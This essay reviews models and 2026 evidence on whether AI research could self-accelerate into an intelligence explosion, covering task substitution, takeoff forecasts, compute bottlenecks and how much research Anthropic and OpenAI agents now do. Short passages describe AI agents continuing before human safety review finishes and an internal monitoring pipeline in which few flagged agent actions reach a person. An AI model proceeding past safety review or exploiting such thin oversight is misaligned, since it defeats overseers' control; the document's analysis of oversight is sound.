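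Most models assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks in AI research is below one. Tadepalli uses 0.61, and reports that models of AI-driven growth usually use 0.5 to 0.67. Those values draw on how capital and labour have replaced each other across the economy, which may be a poor guide to how AI agents replace researchers. Even so, some parts of research are probably hard to do without, since a laboratory that misreads all its results can't make up for it by writing more code. If so, leaving a fixed set of tasks to humans eventually stops the acceleration.

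### When the human share keeps shrinking

It is a strong assumption that the set of human tasks stays fixed, because AI has been taking over more of them. Davidson and colleagues find that automating new tasks fast enough can offset the slowdown from weak links, and Tadepalli derives the rate of automation this requires.

In his model, each advance in AI technology removes some percentage of the tasks that only people can do, so the human share shrinks, for example from 10% to 8% to 6.4%, but never reaches zero. The number of researchers stays the same, and they concentrate on the tasks that remain. Growth still accelerates without limit if efficiency improves fast enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of research and the human share shrinks fast enough to keep raising the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks.

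If technology is measured by software efficiency, as in the equations above, the condition on efficiency is r > 1. The table gives the condition on the human share as the percentage of remaining human tasks that AI must take over each time efficiency doubles.

| Elasticity of substitution | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 16% |
| 0.61 | 20% | 13% |

Even in the top row, where no amount of AI labour can compensate for a missing human task, growth can accelerate indefinitely with people still in the process. This laboratory would pass the majority test when measured by the number of tasks, since people do a shrinking share of them, but it would fail the strict test because it never becomes autonomous.

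With a fixed number of chips, spreading AI over more tasks leaves less of it for each. In Tadepalli's model, a laboratory with three times as much AI labour as human labour gains nothing from further automation once AI can do 75% of the tasks. Total research input is then four times what people supply alone, and it stays there even if AI learns to do the other 25%. Automating the last human task would therefore not change the laboratory's growth, which only more efficient AI or more chips could increase.

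Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. He assumes that the difficulty of a task depends on how long it takes a skilled person, and that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. He estimates how much research work consists of long tasks from the human completion times of the 96 tasks in METR's test suite. On his central estimate, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time its horizon doubles.

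METR found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli credits 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He leaves out the computing power because he wants to know what would happen with a fixed number of chips. These figures imply that software progress alone cuts the remaining human share by more than two-thirds each year. That is about 3.5 times as fast as his condition requires, and fast enough even with an elasticity of zero.

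Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. The human share shrank fast enough in 85% of them. In 49%, efficiency also improved fast enough, so both conditions held. Slow efficiency improvement was the only obstacle in 37%, and human tasks were the only obstacle in 7%. He warns that these percentages are not probabilities of an explosion, because the data are noisy and describe past AI development. They suggest that the difficulty of finding further improvements is more likely to limit growth than the remaining human tasks are.

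The weakest assumption here is that longer tasks are harder. In the research cycle described at the start, a person might choose the problem in an afternoon and then need three weeks to write the code. By Tadepalli's measure, AI should take over choosing the problem long before it takes over the coding, but laboratories have handed over the coding first. If the last human tasks are short acts of judgment, time horizons are of little use for predicting when AI will be able to do them. The tasks in METR's suite also may not represent AI research well, since METR needed tasks that it could give to outsiders and score.

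*The Novelty Bottleneck* gives a reason why human work might persist. In its model, humans handle whatever is new in a job. Better agents reduce the human effort a job takes, but a job ten times as large still takes ten times as much. Research is a search for new things, so it could keep creating work for humans as fast as AI takes over the old work. But a training problem that is new to everyone at a laboratory may be routine for a model that has read about thousands like it.

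Some human work may also remain after AI becomes able to do it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could automate from research that it has automated, because slow adoption or regulation could keep people doing the work. A law that required human approval for every large training run would create a task that no improvement in AI could remove. How much of the work stayed human would then be a political choice, and Tadepalli's falling percentages would level off. If they levelled off at 1%, growth would eventually stop accelerating, but research input could first rise 100-fold if the elasticity is zero, or towards 10,000-fold if it is 0.5.

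### When people set the length of the cycle

The growth equations measure how much work gets done, but not how long each piece takes. Ten extra reviewers can check ten extra results, but if each review takes a week, the laboratory still has to wait a week to get its best idea reviewed. A wait like this can set a minimum length for the improvement cycle, however small the human share becomes.

Toby Ord's study for Forethought contains a theorem about such minimums. He lets T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive cycles, and A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on the capability after each of them. Growth is singular if and only if two things are true:

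- the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time;
- capability grows past every finite level as the cycles continue.

A minimum cycle time rules out a singularity because it breaks the first condition. The second condition fails when the gains shrink so fast that even infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth cycle takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. Capability soon becomes too large to write down, but there is still no singularity, because the cycle times add up to infinity. In another example, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 units of time, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to capability, yet capability reaches infinity in finite time. Singular growth therefore depends on how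 quickly the cycles get shorter, and hardly at all on how much each one achieves.

Doubling times can be misleading because they can fall toward zero without growth becoming singular. If every cycle takes 50 days and the gains keep getting larger, the average doubling time over a cycle will fall to a week, then an hour, then a second. But each cycle still takes 50 days, so capability never becomes infinite in a finite time.

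Ord does not apply the theorem to people, but extending it to them is simple. Suppose a research cycle takes 30 days of work by AI systems and computers, then 20 days of work by people, and improves capability by 10%. A year has 7.3 such cycles, so capability doubles in a year. If the AI systems and computers took no time, the cycle would take 20 days and capability would grow 5.7-fold in a year.

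| Machine days | Human days | Cycles in a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 7.3 | 2.0 times |
| 3 | 20 | 15.9 | 4.5 times |
| 0 | 20 | 18.3 | 5.7 times |
| 0 | 10 | 36.5 | 32 times |

Shortening the cycle from 50 days to 20 makes it 2.5 times as fast, which is Amdahl's limit when people account for 40% of the original time. But because the gains compound, completing 2.5 times as many cycles increases the yearly gain by much more than a factor of 2.5. The bottom row shows that once the machines are fast, helping people decide in 10 days instead of 20 increases the yearly gain more than any further speed-up of the machines could.

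A minimum human time rules out singular growth but not super-exponential growth, because faster machines could achieve more within each 20-day cycle. If capability grew by 10% in the first cycle, and the gain rose by 10 percentage points each cycle after that, capability would grow about 84,000-fold in 18 cycles, or just under a year. The weak links described above are a reason to doubt such gains.

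Burtsev reaches a compatible result with a different model, in which each improvement takes a fixed time to make research better. More research effort speeds up this feedback, but only up to a limit. If each improvement leads to 1.5 times as much improvement in the next round, and a round takes 50 days, improvement can't grow by more than a factor of 1.5 every 50 days, however many researchers and chips the laboratory adds. To raise that limit, the laboratory has to shorten the round or strengthen the feedback.

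A laboratory could try to reduce the delay by having its AI systems build on each result while people spend 20 days reviewing it, then discard the later work if people reject the result. The benefit depends on how often they do. Suppose they reject one result in ten at random, several reviews can run at once, and the AI systems' work takes almost no time. On average, nine good results come before the first bad one, so each 20-day wait yields about nine improvements instead of one. If each raises capability by 10%, together they raise it 2.4-fold in 20 days. If the reviewers never rejected anything, the wait would not slow the research at all.

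It makes sense for AI systems to continue before human review is finished if the review is meant to catch failed ideas, since a wrong guess wastes only computing time. But when the review is meant to stop a dangerous model from being trained, continuing would defeat its purpose. The AI systems then have to wait, so the time people take to review limits the pace of improvement.

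## How takeoff forecasts treat human researchers

Anyone who forecasts how fast AI could go from human level to superintelligence has to decide how to treat human researchers, who need days to read a result. Some forecasts begin after AI has replaced all of these researchers, while others assume that AI takes over their work gradually. The forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, measures speed in multiples of the pace of human research.

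### Starting the clock after people have left

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI systems had fully automated AI research. Such systems, by their standard, can "substitute for any remote R&D workers" at the leading companies, as quoted by Field, Douglas and Krueger in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). AI then does all the research, and growth accelerates if r, the returns to research, is above 1.

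The value of r makes a large difference over a few rounds. Suppose a laboratory with a fixed number of chips takes 100 days to double its software efficiency, each doubling gives it twice as many AI researchers, and no effort is wasted on duplicate work.

| Returns to research (r) | First doubling | Eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 days | 566 days |
| 1.0 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 1.2 | 100 days | 31 days |
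| 2.0 | 100 days | 3 days |

Eth and Davidson think r could well be above 1. In the follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. The eleventh doubling would take 16 hours at the top of that range and about 9,000 years at the bottom.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all put substantial probability on an r above 1. It also argues that these estimates rest on weak data and on models that misdescribe research. Better data might narrow the range of estimates, and the post argues that targeted experiments would be the best way to make progress.

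A forecast that begins after full automation can't show whether people and AI could cause an intelligence explosion together, because it starts from the assumption that their joint work is over.

### Handing over the work gradually

Davidson's earlier model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), measures takeoff from the point where AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it could do all of them. His median estimate for the length of this period was about three years. People have work to do throughout it. If an intelligence explosion requires full autonomy, it can begin only when this takeoff ends.

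A simplified calculation shows how much research can speed up before then. Suppose people working alone would need a year to learn to automate each further 10% of research tasks, and AI does its share of the work instantly. When AI does 20% of the tasks, research goes 1.25 times as fast as it would with people alone, so the next step takes 0.8 years. The last step, from 90% to 100%, takes 0.1 years.

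| Share of tasks that AI can do | Time with people alone | Time with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 60% | 4 years | 2.6 years |
| From 60% to 100% | 4 years | 1 year |

Eight years of progress happen in 3.6 years, and people contribute throughout. By the last step, progress is ten times as fast as it would be if people worked alone.

Gradual automation reduces the jump in research speed when AI replaces the last human researchers. If AI help has already made research five times as fast and full automation would make it ten times as fast, replacing the last people only doubles the pace. A forecaster who ignores the earlier gains would predict a tenfold jump. By then, the laboratory will also have used up some of the easier improvements.

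Davidson and Houlden also combine human and AI labour. They estimate about a 60% chance that automated research compresses more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. These figures depend partly on how far software could improve before it hits a limit, which they estimated by asking various people for their guesses. When a commenter objected, one of them agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than their simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

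### Human research as the unit of speed

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) compare a leading laboratory with an imaginary one that can't use any AI from after 2024 to improve its algorithms. If the imaginary laboratory would need five weeks to make the algorithmic progress that the real one makes in a week, the real one has a progress multiplier of 5. The comparison assumes that neither laboratory significantly increases its computing power.

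The forecast defines four milestones and estimates how long people alone would take to get from each to the next, with a fixed number of researchers and chips. It assumes the first milestone arrives in March 2027.

| Milestone | Median date | Progress multiplier | Time for people alone to reach the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
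| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

A superhuman coder is an AI system that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 copies for every human researcher. The system doesn't have to be good at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that in most cases elite human scientists would direct large teams of these agents. Humans and AI systems would then be improving AI together, five times as fast as humans alone.

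Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding would go about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because the laboratory would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. By Amdahl's formula, a 100-fold gain in coding would make research five times as fast only if coding had taken up about 81% of the time. That share seems high, although they also count gains from setting priorities more flexibly, which the formula leaves out.

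The next milestone requires research taste, which Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes as skill at selecting experiments that produce useful results. This skill is valuable because a laboratory doesn't have the resources to run every experiment its staff think of. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder already has, or very nearly has, the research skills needed for the milestone. They give a 25% chance that it needs new training exercises but no more computing power, which would take people about two years. They give a 30% chance that it needs much more computing power and a 30% chance that it requires solving an open scientific problem, and they expect either to take people about five years.

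The simulation gives a median of about four months for four years of human progress, because the multiplier rises from 5 towards 25 as the AI systems get better at research. The same progress would take almost ten months at a constant multiplier of 5. Four forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a median closer to seven months.

The median times add up to 118 years for people alone to get from superhuman coders to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to take about one year with AI. Only four of those 118 years of progress happen while people still direct the research. If AI never got beyond superhuman coding and people kept directing the research at five times the old pace, the same progress would take about 24 years. Almost all of the speed in the forecast therefore comes from AI taking over research judgment.

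AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* gives a reason to think the human-directed stage might be short. Two of its forecasters expect the first superhuman coder to have at least as much research taste as a typical researcher at a leading laboratory, even though the definition doesn't require it.

It is very hard to estimate how long humans would take without AI, because there is no precedent for people developing superintelligence on their own. The forecasters' 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Their interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

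A later version gives joint improvement a smaller effect. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because it projects that AI will speed up research less before that point. With Lifland's settings, the model's median time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is five years. Lifland's own median, which also reflects considerations outside the model, is two years, and Kokotajlo's is one and a half.

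Research taste is even more important in this model. In 38% of the runs with Lifland's settings, improvements in AI's research taste alone are enough to produce a singularity. Many of the other runs still reach superintelligence quickly. The result is very sensitive to how much taste AI gains each time effective training compute doubles. If AI gains little, people keep choosing the experiments for longer.

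However, a progress multiplier doesn't show who does the research. A laboratory where brilliant scientists direct fast coding agents could have a multiplier of 5, and so could a fully automated laboratory whose AI systems choose experiments badly. The multiplier is therefore suitable for a test based on growth but not for one based on autonomy.

### The people outside the laboratory

An AI laboratory also depends on people who design chips, work in factories and build power stations. The number who could keep their jobs during an intelligence explosion depends on its type. Forethought describes three types, based on feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. The last column of the table is an inference from what each type covers.

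| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Where human labour could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Chip design, factories, construction and power supply |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Factories, construction and power supply |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Little of the production chain, mainly ownership and regulation |

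A software explosion could happen while the whole chip industry still relied on human labour. A definition that excluded all human labour would therefore rule out the type of explosion these forecasts study.

Hardware loops would probably keep people involved for longer. Even if AI designed a better chip in an afternoon, workers would still have to equip a factory to make it. Forethought expects explosions that involve hardware to start more gradually than a software explosion, though they could eventually become very fast. They could also happen without a software explosion. A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while a full-stack explosion would spread it across many countries and industries.

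### Computing power as the bottleneck

Removing people from AI research might not be enough to cause a software explosion if the research also needs more experiments than the laboratory's chips can run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this with a model in which AI can perfectly replace human researchers, so total research labour is the number of people plus the number of AI copies the laboratory can run. If a laboratory had 1,000 researchers and a million equally good AI copies, dismissing all the people would reduce total labour by only about 0.1%.

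The scarce input in this model is research compute, the computing power available for experiments, which stays fixed. Plentiful AI researchers can make up for scarce experiments, for example by designing them more carefully, if the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour is above 1. If it is below 1, they run out of experiments to learn from.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
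|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

As in Jones's equation, φ is the effect of past progress on new discoveries and λ allows for duplicated effort. The new term, γ, is the weight of research compute. The bottom row gives the familiar condition that r must be above 1. The condition in the top row is much harder to meet. If φ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

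The elasticity estimate uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. Over this period, wages rose while computing power became much cheaper. If laboratories responded by using far more computing power per employee, that suggests computing power and employees are good substitutes.

Their baseline estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, well above 1. They then measured research compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

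The estimates disagree because the largest models grew so quickly. An invented laboratory shows how the same history can support both.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 1 | 2 |
| Price of a unit of computing power | 1 | ½ |
| Computing power per employee | 1 | 16 |
| Computing power for one large experiment | 1 | 32 |
| Price of one large experiment | 1 | 16 |
| Large experiments per employee | 1 | ½ |

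Labour has become four times as expensive relative to computing power, and the laboratory uses 16 times as much computing power per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2. But a large experiment has become eight times as expensive relative to labour, and the laboratory runs half as many per employee. Measured with large experiments instead of computing power, the elasticity is one third.

It isn't clear which measure to use. The baseline has better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for model size should not have changed the result. The second measure also has a serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024, and they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on research compute as on training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments a company could run constant in their data.

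The baseline result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, the estimated elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across checks like this one, but in their model an elasticity below 1 makes a software explosion implausible.

Better research judgment could ease the compute bottleneck. If experiments a thousandth the size of the largest models reliably predict what will work on those models, a laboratory can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. Whitfill and Wu treat this ability to extrapolate as fixed. If AI systems became much better at it than people, the number of useful experiments could rise without more chips, which would make AI 2027's emphasis on research taste easier to defend.

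### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 who worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Seventeen described a similar route to automated AI research. At first, AI tools speed up coding and other tasks, but people still have to oversee the work. Next, AI does parts of the research by itself while people set the direction. Finally, it carries out complete research cycles.

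One frontier-company researcher called human time "a very key constraint on progress" but expected it to stop being one once AI could judge its own answers well enough. A professor predicted that companies would try to remove people as soon as people became the bottleneck. Both expected people to limit the pace of progress only temporarily.

Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often thought having ideas would be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in bulk. Participants mentioned computing power as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, although participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth in 16 interviews.

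Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. They may also have joined because they already believed in rapid progress, and their employers have a commercial reason to encourage that belief. Academics can damage their reputations by talking about an intelligence explosion.

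Field and colleagues defined "intelligence explosion" for their interviewees as AI developing ever better AI until the process "no longer requires human intervention", so the interviews can't show what researchers themselves mean by the term. A participant who expected very fast progress by humans and AI together, but doubted that people would become unnecessary, could therefore sound sceptical about an explosion. Their definition of AI systems for automating research was much looser than Eth and Davidson's, requiring only that the systems contribute meaningfully to developing leading models. The sample was also small and not random, as only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

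### Why new data may not settle the dispute

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society often talked past one another because they had different expectations of how automation would proceed. The report describes four such expectations.

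| Picture | What happens to progress | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Research becomes 10, 100, then 1,000 times as productive | Their involvement falls towards zero |
| Fizzle | Automation increases, but capabilities level off early | AI does more and more of their work |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI can't do hold back the whole | They stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very rapid | They remain central as new kinds of work appear |

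The expanding pie scenario is the most relevant to joint improvement. It resembles the argument in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that new problems keep creating work for people. If progress accelerated enough, this scenario would count as an intelligence explosion by the test of growth, but never by the test of autonomy. The fizzle scenario could meet the test of autonomy but not the test of growth, because AI could end up doing nearly all the research without causing an explosion.

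Toner and colleagues warn that evidence from inside AI companies may not show whether to expect an explosion or a plateau. If AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks, someone who expects an explosion will say that this speeds up the automation of the rest. Someone who expects a plateau can reply that AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so progress on them only brings the next obstacle closer. Weaknesses in AI systems are equally ambiguous. When these systems struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could see a lack of general intelligence, while others blamed the software that connected the models to the computer.

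Evidence could help resolve the disagreement. If AI systems learned to set research directions as well as the best scientists, that would remove one of the main bottlenecks in the Amdahl picture. Toner and colleagues also suggest watching whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that are hard to automate. If they do, it would support the expanding pie picture, although someone who expects an explosion could still predict that AI will soon learn the new work too.

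## What people and AI systems each contribute to AI research in 2026

Since the CSET workshop in July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed figures on how their researchers use AI, and outside groups have run their own tests. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, while people at both companies still choose the research problems. The companies produced most of these figures themselves, and they have a commercial reason to make their products look useful. The figures also cover some parts of research much better than others, because counting lines of code is far easier than judging whether someone chose a good problem.

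### Writing code and running experiments

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's shared codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic considers this estimate conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's code and other software generated some of the rest. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

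The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Many of its staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how producing eight times as much code would affect a researcher's output. Assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, he found that output more than doubles in every standard economic model he tried. For example, if coding and all other work have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa presents this as his own opinion and notes that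 others at METR disagree.

People replying to Kwa question what the extra code is for. If every idea needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and coding used to take half the time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now write much more code per idea, and some of it is probably worth less. One commenter reports testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before.

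Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save the company four years of work, because it would never have assigned someone to the job for that long.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in its research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was shorter than the human working time. These figures count all running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday.

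The agents also help researchers get experiments running. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments failed. Fewer people now come, and one team has stopped holding them. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But the company also had far more computing power by then, so the increase wasn't due to AI alone.

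### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The faster code must still pass a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training runs. Comparing models is more informative, because they all start from the same code.

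Anthropic's agents have also designed their own experiments. Researchers gave them the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents' score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak supervisor got 60 and the strong model got 80, for example, reaching 65 would close a quarter of the gap.

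Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with one another, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

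The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as two people working ordinary weeks, who would have spent about 80 hours between them. That is part of the advantage of using agents, since a laboratory can run many at once. But the extra hours were so useful only because the score told the agents whether each attempt had worked. Much research has no such score, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies have automated.

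### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no score to show whether they were succeeding. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to AI agents. They then asked the original researchers to review the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agents work on the same question without seeing the original paper. The agents couldn't look up the answers, which weren't online or in the training data.

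One question was about how language models take on different personas and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that works with tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments, and web access.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. This surprised the study's collaborators, nearly all of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

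The agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to those the human researchers had started with. The agents then tested these ideas on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on them too quickly. The agent with the question about personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could exist, which its reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

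The system's own AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, and they never recommended accepting a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed better data or a new approach. This might mean that AI systems are better at judging research than at doing it, but both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

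Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using software that OpenAI built for its own models. This agent improved on the earlier result by finding real data that had changed over time, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days. Its other failures were much the same as before.

Two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose, as a possible source of bias, that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. I don't think bias explains the rejections, because the AI reviewers found many of the same faults. The choice of model is a more serious limitation. Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's strongest model even then, and the team couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic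 had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research.

It is also unclear how much these failures matter for building better models. If Favaro and Clark are right that most progress comes from scaling something up and fixing what breaks, a laboratory could improve its models quickly even with agents that can't write a good conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

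The study measures what agents can do alone, so it can't show how well people and agents perform together. A researcher who checked on an agent after five hours and told it to use real data might have kept several days of work from being wasted. That would have taken a few minutes and hardly shown up in any count of hours or lines of code.

### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgment. In real sessions from early 2026, it found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem went in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

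Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had made a poor choice, so this result does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and in those cases the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The two results allow a rough calculation. Suppose a laboratory let Mythos Preview make every decision, and the model improved on 64% of the researcher's weak choices and 20% of the strong ones. It would improve on more than half of the choices overall only if more than 68% of them were weak. The real figure could be different, since most choices are probably neither clearly weak nor clearly strong. But the model could still be a useful adviser if the researcher could tell when to listen to it.

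OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The phases come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Between January and August 2026, agents produced more text in every phase, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Plans can be very short, though, so agents could still be doing a large share of the planning. OpenAI gives clearer evidence when it says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

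People at OpenAI used that authority in August, when they found early signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. They restricted work on it to more secure systems. The following week, OpenAI's computing power for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. So people could decide which research went ahead, but they slowed research as a whole much less than they slowed work on models of Astra's class.

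### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At AL0, the lowest level, AI plays no part. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, or full autonomy, an AI system identifies a problem, then plans, develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement.

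Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including the part Claude led, was at AL3 or above, so people were still closely directing at least 64%. None had reached AL5.

Even where Claude leads, a person writes the prompt and may make the most important decision in doing so. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, which can show how people and Claude divided a task but not how much each contributed to a better model.

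Human supervision has also become limited in places. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. Another system checks the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 of them a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as an AI system that does clearly specified research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher days. Under this definition, people still choose the tasks and direct the work, so a system could meet it fully without coming any closer to meeting the strict test for an intelligence explosion.

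The agents do not yet work very independently even on shorter tasks. When they successfully completed tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. These figures cover the six months to July and leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the sessions, which could have introduced some errors. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it expects even that system to work under human supervision.

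### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI studied how fast the models themselves are improving, which these figures do not measure. It looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability since 2023 and found strong evidence of it in three, including its Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons. The data fitted best when reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, had their own straight trend line. These models brought a sudden jump in performance, then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

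Reasoning models first appeared in 2024, when AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code. So progress probably sped up with these models because people found a better method, not because AI was doing the research.

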